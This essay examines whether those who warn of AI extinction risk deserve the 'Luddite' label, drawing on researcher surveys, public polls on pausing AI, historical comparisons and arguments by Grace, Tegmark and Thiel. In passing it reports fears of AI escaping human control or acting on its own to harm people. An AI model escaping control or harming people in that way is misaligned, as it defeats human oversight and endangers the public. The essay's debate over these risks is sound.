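Critics attacked the 2023 wave in print, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace answered a range of objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. AI Impacts also paid respondents, which should have attracted some people without strong opinions. About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because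 of the extinction questions.

Her best evidence is that people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Activists rushing to fill in the survey can't explain that median. But people who had barely considered the subject were presumably guessing, so their answers are better evidence of what researchers believe than of how dangerous AI is. The comparison also comes from the 2023 survey, which had a 15 percent response rate. The 2024 survey had a lower response rate and a higher median.

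Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI safety, paid for the 2023 research. Grace replied that she has little reason to please her funders because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Her answer is reasonable, but the same survey paid for by a sponsor skeptical of AI risk would be more convincing.

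The 2024 respondents probably included too few employees of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names. This makes the survey less representative of the industry but better evidence against the theory that warnings about AI are a sales pitch. Alexander used it that way, pointing out that most respondents were academics without a company affiliation.

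Portfolio also mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern. Only 3 percent named existential risk. This is probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4 percent response rate. The results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about fake videos. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

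People who chose to attend a talk on the subject gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard with a question adapted from the one for researchers. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among researchers in 2023. People who already feared AI were probably keener to attend. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and replaced the blank space with a choice of ranges, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. Any of these changes could have raised the answers.

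Wording can matter even more than that. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the phrasing, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but some may have written "5 percent" when they meant "very unlikely". If many did, fewer than the reported third of respondents in 2023 combined hope with serious fear.

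### What the public tells pollsters

The American public is less optimistic about AI than experts are. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. But someone who expects little good from AI may still expect a great deal from other technologies, such as new medicines.

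In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent said the same of it escaping human control. Of the respondents who had used chatbots, 85 percent found them at least somewhat helpful.

SmarterArticles concludes that the same population fears the machines and uses them. That is true of the population as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular person does both. If 60 percent of the sample had used a chatbot, then 51 percent of the sample found one helpful, and the overlap with the 53 percent who feared destruction could be anywhere from 4 to 51 percent of the sample. A table of chatbot users' answers to the question about destruction would narrow this range. Even then, finding a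 chatbot useful is weak evidence of liking technology, since many people depend on technology they dislike.

In a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered American voters, described by Grace and colleagues, the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than the rest. This partly supports the stereotype that people fear what they don't know, but AI researchers, who know it far better, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. People who are already relaxed about AI may also be quicker to try it, in which case trying it didn't change their minds.

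CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and they were optimistic about the scientific advances AI might bring. The overall results don't show how many of the worried people shared that optimism, but those who did held a position similar to that of Amodei, who hopes for medical advances and wants to limit the speed of AI development.

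Other polls on slowing or pausing AI have found very different levels of support. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Irtafax's Ukrainian-language article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* covers a poll that Public First conducted for the news organisation Politico in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives a figure from the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulating AI.

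| Pollster or sponsor | What people could support | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence | 68% of likely US voters |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | A pause, because AI is already advanced enough | 45.1% to 50.8%, depending on the country |
| AI Policy Institute | Regulating AI or slowing its development | 83% of Americans |

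The highest figure, 83 percent, is for the loosest proposal, "regulating or slowing" AI. Anyone who wants a rule against fake videos can support that, so the 83 percent must include many people who want AI to advance as fast as it can within the law. Public First's question was harder to agree with because it also offered the opposite view, that developers should continue since more powerful models would bring great benefits. Between 30.6 and 39.8 percent of people chose the opposite view.

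The difference is clearest on the American right. In the Data for Progress poll, 63 percent of Republican voters supported the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. A Public First survey conducted within a week of that poll's publication found that 44 percent of Trump's 2024 voters favoured a pause and 40 percent favoured continuing. Republicans and Trump voters don't overlap exactly, and a bill that promises rules sounds different from a claim that AI is already good enough. A poll can't establish how many people fit the selective sense of "Luddite" when a change of wording moves the result by nearly twenty points.

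Public First also asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. In each country, between 55 and 65 percent called this almost certain, a substantial risk or a moderate risk. On average, only 12 percent chose "almost certain". If everyone who saw at least a moderate risk were a Luddite in the general sense, most people in six rich countries would oppose technology itself. That is hard to believe, but this is a common-sense argument and not a finding of the poll.

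### The comparison that would settle it

None of these figures shows whether people who fear AI tend to dislike other technologies. To measure that, a pollster could ask a random sample how they feel about technologies such as vaccines, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and space travel, and combine the answers into a score. The score should leave out AI, because otherwise it would partly measure fear of AI itself. The pollster could then compare the scores of people who fear an AI disaster with those of people who don't.

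A difference between the groups could have causes other than hostility to technology. Some people are anxious about most things, and would worry about climate change and burglary as well as AI. Others distrust large companies, which make both chatbots and genetically modified seeds. To test these explanations, the pollster would also need to ask about crime and business.

The size of the difference would matter as much as its existence. Suppose 30 percent of people who fear AI disliked technology in general, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. ITIF could fairly mention that link, but anyone who called a worried person a Luddite because of it would be wrong seven times out of ten.

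## Whether the comparison holds as an argument

Even a perfect survey could only show how people who fear AI feel about other technologies. It could not show whether resembling a Luddite counts against them. Two groups can be alike in some ways and different in others, so an accuser has to say which likeness matters. Five points of comparison cover most of what people have in mind:

1. Scope: how much technology the person opposes.
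2. Ground: whether the person fears for a livelihood or fears a catastrophe.
3. Means: whether the person breaks machines, seeks new laws or pays for research.
4. Position: whether the person is a worker or someone who builds and owns the technology.
5. Remedy: what would satisfy the person.

| | Scope | Ground | Means | Position | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–1817 | Particular machines, or particular uses of them | Livelihood and the quality of goods | Petitions, threats, machine-breaking, murder in one case | Workers | Agreed rates and trade rules in the Midlands, removal of machines in Yorkshire |
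| Musk, 2015 | Autonomous weapons | Catastrophe | Research money and open letters | Owner of technology companies | Safer AI and a weapons ban |
| Signers of the pause letter, 2023 | Training of the largest AI systems | Mainly catastrophe, also jobs | An open letter | Mixed, including researchers and company heads | A pause of at least six months |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Superintelligence and research leading to it | Extinction | A book, and a treaty that states would enforce | Researchers outside the AI companies | A worldwide halt |
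| Amodei, 2026 | Fully automated AI improvement | Catastrophe | Essays, laws, agreements between companies | Head of an AI company | Speed limits |

Musk is listed under scope only because he signed the July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons. ITIF also attacked the campaign against those weapons, but nominated it separately from the warnings about an AI apocalypse that won the award.

### Opposing some machines and not others

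People who defend Musk or Yudkowsky usually start by saying that a man who builds rockets, or who wants medicine to make people cleverer, can't be a Luddite. But the Luddites were selective too. Framework knitters earned their living at a machine and are not known to have objected to most others. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, claims that textile workers had "actively embraced" earlier innovations that made their work lighter and safer. That is too sweeping for the croppers, whose opinion of other inventions is mostly unknown, but the hand-loom weavers had certainly profited from spinning machines.

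"I favour most technology" is a good answer to the charge of opposing technology in general, but it doesn't distinguish the accused from the original Luddites, because a Nottingham knitter could have said the same in 1812.

Some defenders reject the Luddite label while also defending the original Luddites. Perelman, in the essay that ACM Ubiquity reposted, wrote that the original Luddites "did not seek to stop all innovation" in their industry, and also thought it absurd to call Musk a Luddite. These claims can both be true, because he used the historical sense of the word in the first and the general sense in the second. But a reader who notices the switch may wonder why Musk should mind being compared to people who did not oppose all innovation.

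Admirers of the Luddites make the same connection between past and present that ITIF made as an insult. Discourse Magazine warns that treating today's struggles and those of the past as one continuous resistance to technology is empowering but can blind people to "a much more complicated present".

### Livelihood and catastrophe

People who warn about AI risk differ from the Luddites much more clearly in why they object. Brian Merchant described Luddism in Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024) as "questioning who machinery serves". Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligent machine would serve anyone. A cropper might have stopped complaining if he had owned the shearing frames, but Yudkowsky expects the owner of a superintelligence to die along with everyone else.

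This difference makes the usual answer to the Luddites, that customers gained more from cheap cloth than croppers lost, useless against Yudkowsky. But it also means a critic could fairly say that he has less evidence than the Luddites had. A boundary 2 review of Gavin Mueller's book on Luddism says that they could see "an immediate future of immiseration" in front of them. They could count the shearing frames in the next valley, while Yudkowsky has to argue from how AI systems behave now to how much stronger ones would behave later.

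A dispute in December 2022 showed that people who object to the same technology for different reasons can want different policies. Digital artists had protested against AI-made pictures on the website ArtStation, and some were reportedly trying to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright law. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, the researcher Matthew Barnett advised people who worried about extinction not to adopt the artists' policies. He wrote that AI development depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that copyright rules would restrict only the data. Computing power and algorithms could keep improving, while safety researchers might lose data they needed. He thought that talking to a system trained only on works out of copyright might be like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago.

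Several readers objected. One wrote that almost any rule that makes risky AI research harder will slow it down. Another wrote that the artists were asking for consent or payment, not for a ban on training with their work. "Neo-Luddite" may therefore have been unfair to the artists. Barnett was still right that the two groups want different remedies. Payment for training data could satisfy an artist who has lost income, but it would do nothing for someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

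### Means and position

None of the modern people in the table has broken a machine. Yudkowsky comes closest, because he has said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre run in violation of an international agreement. States would do this openly under a treaty, so it is more like enforcing an arms agreement than smashing frames at night, though people in a country that had never signed the treaty might reject that distinction.

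Private violence has happened too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the motive for an attack on a chief executive to the same "doomer" writings that inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. People in AI safety condemned the attack, and one statement called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Protesters worried about superintelligence have mostly made hedged demands, such as asking company heads to promise to pause if everyone else does. The Luddites threatened violence in their letters, while people in AI safety have condemned it, but those who tell the public that everyone may die can't be sure how every listener will respond.

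People who warn about AI risk also come from a different class than the Luddites did. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of a book by Tegmark, Impett places the AI safety movement in a tradition of physicists who popularise science, "with an admixture of wealthy industrialists", and denies that it began among worried engineers in AI laboratories. That description is less accurate now that more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but those employees are not in the croppers' position either.

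A person's position matters mainly because it affects how far to trust their warning. A cropper stood to gain if Parliament banned the shearing frame, so Parliament had some reason to discount his warnings. Amodei makes his money from the technology he wants to slow, although some of the rules he wants would also help his company. Yudkowsky and Soares also have an interest in their warning, because their institute depends on donors who think the danger is real, but this interest is much smaller than a share in an AI company.

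### The argument from definition

ITIF's definition of a Luddite covers anyone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies. Yudkowsky and Soares seek to do that, and the signers of the pause letter sought a delay of at least six months, so by this definition they are Luddites. The argument fails only when the accuser adds that Luddites are enemies of progress. That is true of people who oppose technology in general, but the definition also includes people who oppose only one technology.

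Perelman answered by asking whether supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol were "all mere Luddites", a label hardly anyone would apply to them. The 1968 treaty limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and the 1987 protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

ITIF has a limited defence, because its definition refers to introducing new technologies and both treaties restrict old ones. Refrigerators had been using the ozone-destroying chemicals for more than fifty years by 1987. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better example because it forbids states to develop any biological weapons, including ones not yet invented. Russell and Tegmark compared the campaign against autonomous weapons to this ban, and noted that President Nixon had emphasised that the ban would not harm American security.

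An accuser could accept the examples and say that the treaties' supporters were Luddites who happened to be right, but then the word is no longer a criticism. Or the accuser could define a Luddite more narrowly, as someone who seeks to hold back a technology that would do more good than harm. This is probably what most people mean by the insult. But to apply it to Yudkowsky, the accuser would first have to show that superintelligence would do more good than harm, and showing that would refute him without calling him a Luddite.

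The treaties show that holding back a technology can be wise, but they are weak evidence that it would be wise with AI. Manufacturers found other chemicals to replace the ones that damaged the ozone layer, so the world gave up little, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, and a similar agreement on AI would favor the leading companies.

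### Two attempts to narrow the word

Katja Grace argued in December 2022, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that "Technological choice is not luddism". Some technologies are better than others, so someone who wants a technologically rich future should want the good ones and leave out the bad. She wrote that if advanced AI is very likely to destroy the world, keeping it out is "about as luddite as refusing to have radioactive toothpaste". She accepted that people use "Luddite" for someone who opposes progress in the form of technology, but avoiding that mistake does not require endorsing every technology regardless of whether it brings progress.

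Grace's argument depends on its "if". She wrote that about half of the researchers surveyed were more pessimistic than she was, and she put the median researcher's estimate of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent. It is much harder to decide about a technology with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and a good chance of curing most diseases than about radioactive toothpaste. Even the toothpaste was once a matter of opinion, and in the 1940s a Berlin company sold it and advertised its benefits for the teeth and gums. People learned that it was a bad product from evidence about radiation, which no principle about choosing among technologies could have supplied. Grace's argument shows that a reasonable person may reject a particular technology, but it does not show that AI is the one to reject.

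In a footnote, she guessed that the real Luddites also saw the machines they opposed as the opposite of progress, and asked whether they were wrong to want to avoid them. This is more consistent than defending Musk by distancing him from the croppers, though it oddly implies that the Luddites were not guilty of Luddism.

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) used "Luddites" only for a small group who "are convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI". He sorted opinions about human-level AI by when people expect it to arrive and whether they think it will be good for humanity. Techno-skeptics think it is so far off that worrying about it is silly. Digital utopians think it may well come this century and are nearly certain that the outcome will be good. His main example of a digital utopian was Google co-founder Larry Page, who worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia. Members of the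 beneficial-AI movement, including Tegmark, think that the outcome is open and that safety research can improve it.

Under this scheme, a Luddite has to meet both conditions. Musk met neither in 2015, and Amodei doesn't qualify now, since he expects enormous benefits from AI if developers go slowly enough. Yudkowsky and Soares come close, because they are almost certain that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want to stop it. But they don't object to chess programs, or to superintelligence built by people who know how to control it. Both men attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which Tegmark treats as the point when the beneficial-AI movement began to go mainstream.

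Tegmark's scheme has no place for someone who thinks disaster is fairly likely but not certain and wants to stop until the odds improve. By October 2025 he was supporting a prohibition on superintelligence himself. He has since proposed dividing the AI safety community into those who would race to superintelligence "safely" and those who would not race at all. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes him and complains that most of that movement's money and influence is with the first group.

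In 2017 Tegmark also left Luddites out of the three schools of thought that he said everyone should take seriously, because each of the three included leading experts. A lack of leading experts is a poor reason to ignore a view, since experts can all be late to notice something. Tegmark's own book describes how long most AI researchers ignored the concerns he shares.

### The record of false alarms

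Another argument for the charge is that people have always predicted disaster from new technology and always been wrong. In 2026, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* listed nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that were supposed to destroy civilisation, with AI as the latest. Civilisation is still here, and the essay suggests that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply. But it adds that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves separate judgement, a caution that people leave out when they argue only that past alarms failed, so this one will too.

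A rule devised by the French mathematician Laplace gives a rough idea of how much evidence such a record provides. After *n* cases without a disaster, it puts the chance of a disaster in the next case at 1 in *n* + 2. The chance is therefore 1 in 7, or about 14 percent, after five false alarms, and about 4.5 percent after twenty. It falls to 1 percent only after 98. The rule is crude, because it treats all alarms as equally credible and assumes no other knowledge of the risk. But it suggests that a short list of false alarms can't do much to refute researchers' median estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

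Some of the cases on the list should not count as failures. A warning has failed only if the time it gave has passed without the disaster, and not because people acted on the warning. The warning about overpopulation did fail. In the late 1960s some writers expected hundreds of millions of people to starve within about a decade, but farmers grew far more food. The warning about nuclear war has not been tested, because it concerned what would happen in such a war. Governments reduced many kinds of pollution partly because people had raised the alarm. The worst forecasts about warming are about years still to come.

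The fears of the 1920s were partly borne out. Palladium reports that after the First World War nearly every thinker in the West worried that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Weapons did go on getting more destructive, but they have not so far destroyed civilisation. Some of these thinkers also foresaw the bombing of cities, though they greatly overestimated its effect on the outcome of wars.

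Palladium's history counts against calling this kind of fear Luddite. According to that history, popular dread of a technological apocalypse appeared only after 1918, not during the industrial revolution, and it helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. If this is right, Yudkowsky's forerunners are the campaigners for disarmament, and the Luddites belong to a separate tradition. Critics could still use the disarmament campaigners as an unflattering comparison, because the League failed.

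The record of past warnings of human extinction is also biased, because nobody would be alive to read about one that came true. Survivors will always find that such warnings were false, whether the dangers are common or rare. Their survival is still some evidence, just as a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to think that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. Warnings of smaller disasters are more informative, because those disasters leave witnesses. If warnings about drugs, dams and reactors had nearly always been false, that would be a reason to doubt the next one, but many were true.

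### Whether AI can be a small exception

A knitter who opposed one kind of frame could leave the rest of technology alone. Peter Thiel argues that nobody can oppose AI in that way. Much of his argument appears in *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’*, a December 2025 interview in The Spectator.

1. Technology has progressed slowly since the 1970s, except in computing and a few related fields.
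2. Fear is part of the reason. Nuclear weapons made people wonder whether science had become too dangerous, and after some delay they began to regulate it and slow it down.
3. AI may be the only large source of growth left. If there is no other, Thiel said, "we would be out of our minds not to take it".

If he is right, stopping AI would stop most progress, whatever the people who stop it think of vaccines or rockets. This makes his remark about a Luddite who wants to stop "all science" easier to understand.

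The first step is partly true. Airliners are no faster than they were in 1970, but solar panels and gene sequencing have become far cheaper. Thiel's opinion of AI weakens the third step. He told The Spectator that AI was not big enough to solve America's budget deficit. If so, delaying AI would sacrifice little growth, though he could reply that a little growth is better than none. The argument works better for someone like Amodei, who expects decades of medical progress within a few years. But a technology that could do that would probably also be powerful enough to be dangerous. In the interview the Hoover Institution published as *Apocalypse Now* (2024), Thiel agreed that AI has apocalyptic potential.

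A huge number of people could still die because cures were delayed. About 60 million people die every year. On the most generous assumption, superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, so a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion). If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points.

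It is hard to say whether an extra year would add that much safety. In her essay for AI Impacts, Grace pointed out that an extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and that people would need to use only a tiny fraction of them well. But few people know how to help, and those who do might learn less if they had no new systems to study.

Grace also thought the world could have many of the benefits without the danger. She wrote that wider use of existing kinds of AI could plausibly do a lot for medicine and longevity, and that developers could turn from general systems to medical ones. She admitted that others disagree. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how useful a specialised system can be. But a biologist might get even more from a system that reads the literature, plans experiments and corrects its own mistakes, and such a system is much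 closer to what the prohibitionists fear. Yudkowsky would give up an exemption for biology if it complicated enforcement, so he can't rely on Grace's reply as much as supporters of the October 2025 statement can.

A temporary limit would also sacrifice much less than a permanent one. Grace found the idea that AI research would never restart after a halt "so wild" that she suspected she was missing part of the reasoning. But elsewhere in the essay she says that regulation or public distaste often slows things by much more than a year or two, and that uninformed rules are perfectly good at slowing a broad field. She meant this to encourage people who want to slow AI, but Thiel could quote it against her, because clumsy rules that outlast their purpose would hold back medical AI as well.

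### Whether a limit needs a world government

Thiel worries at least as much about who would enforce a limit. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he said in his second lecture that people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "argue for world government to stop science". Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, restates the case in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* for readers who don't take the prophecy literally. He argues that frightened people may accept a single global authority because it promises to keep them safe, and that a country which starts out defending freedom can become that authority. Reason reports that Thiel saw the beginnings of such a system in tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, so he thinks it has started to form even without limits on AI.

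Grace answered that people often hold back without a government making them. The whole world avoids eating sand, for example, because almost nobody wants to. If everyone understood that AI would kill its makers, good information might be enough to stop people from building it.

She worked out the less extreme cases as a game between two developers. Building AI costs 1 unit, and a developer who builds alone takes 10 from the other. With no risk of disaster, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if either builds, there is a chance *p* that both lose 10 instead. Building alone is worth

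−1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*,

which is better than nothing only if *p* is below 45 percent. Grace set *p* at 50 percent. Each developer then wants to do whatever the other does, so two developers who trust each other can both hold back without anyone to police them.

At 5 to 10 percent, Grace's figure for the median researcher, developers in the same game do better by building. But Grace said she had made up the game's payoffs, which treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If each developer counts extinction as a loss of 100, building alone is worth 9 − 110*p*, where *p* is the probability of extinction, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 8 percent. Whether restraint needs an enforcer therefore depends on how likely developers think extinction is and how much they care about it. A developer who thinks the warnings are nonsense will build anyway, and somebody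 would have to stop him. Thiel's objection to enforcement is serious, and people who want a treaty have to answer it even if they support every other technology.

### What an accurate label leaves open

Even if Yudkowsky were a Luddite in every sense of the word, his warning could still be true. The croppers were Luddites in the original sense, and they were right about what machines would do to their trade. Perelman called ITIF's labels "ad hominem", meaning that ITIF was attacking people without addressing their claims.

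The label "Luddite" can be useful when people ask others to take their word for something. Most readers can't check an argument about how AI systems acquire goals, so they judge it partly by who is making it, and an open letter with famous signatures encourages this. If a critic warns about 90 percent of new technologies, whether they are safe or dangerous, her next warning is no evidence of danger. If another critic warns about half of the dangerous ones and 5 percent of the safe ones, his warning multiplies the odds of danger by ten. Being a Luddite in the general sense would be a good reason to ignore the first critic's warnings.

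The accused are enthusiastic about other technologies, which is some evidence that they don't raise the alarm about everything. Their enthusiasm can't distinguish them from the framework knitters, and it supports their case only modestly, because a person can be selective and still fear the wrong thing.

Fear of the word has also discouraged people from speaking. Tegmark recalls that before 2015 mainstream AI researchers often dismissed talk of risk as "Luddite scaremongering", and that many researchers he knew kept their concerns quiet for fear of looking like "alarmist technophobes". Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who opposed trying to slow AI research through regulation because he expected the attempt to fail and to make AI researchers see the safety community as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". When experts keep quiet for reasons like these, outsiders can't infer that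 they see no danger.
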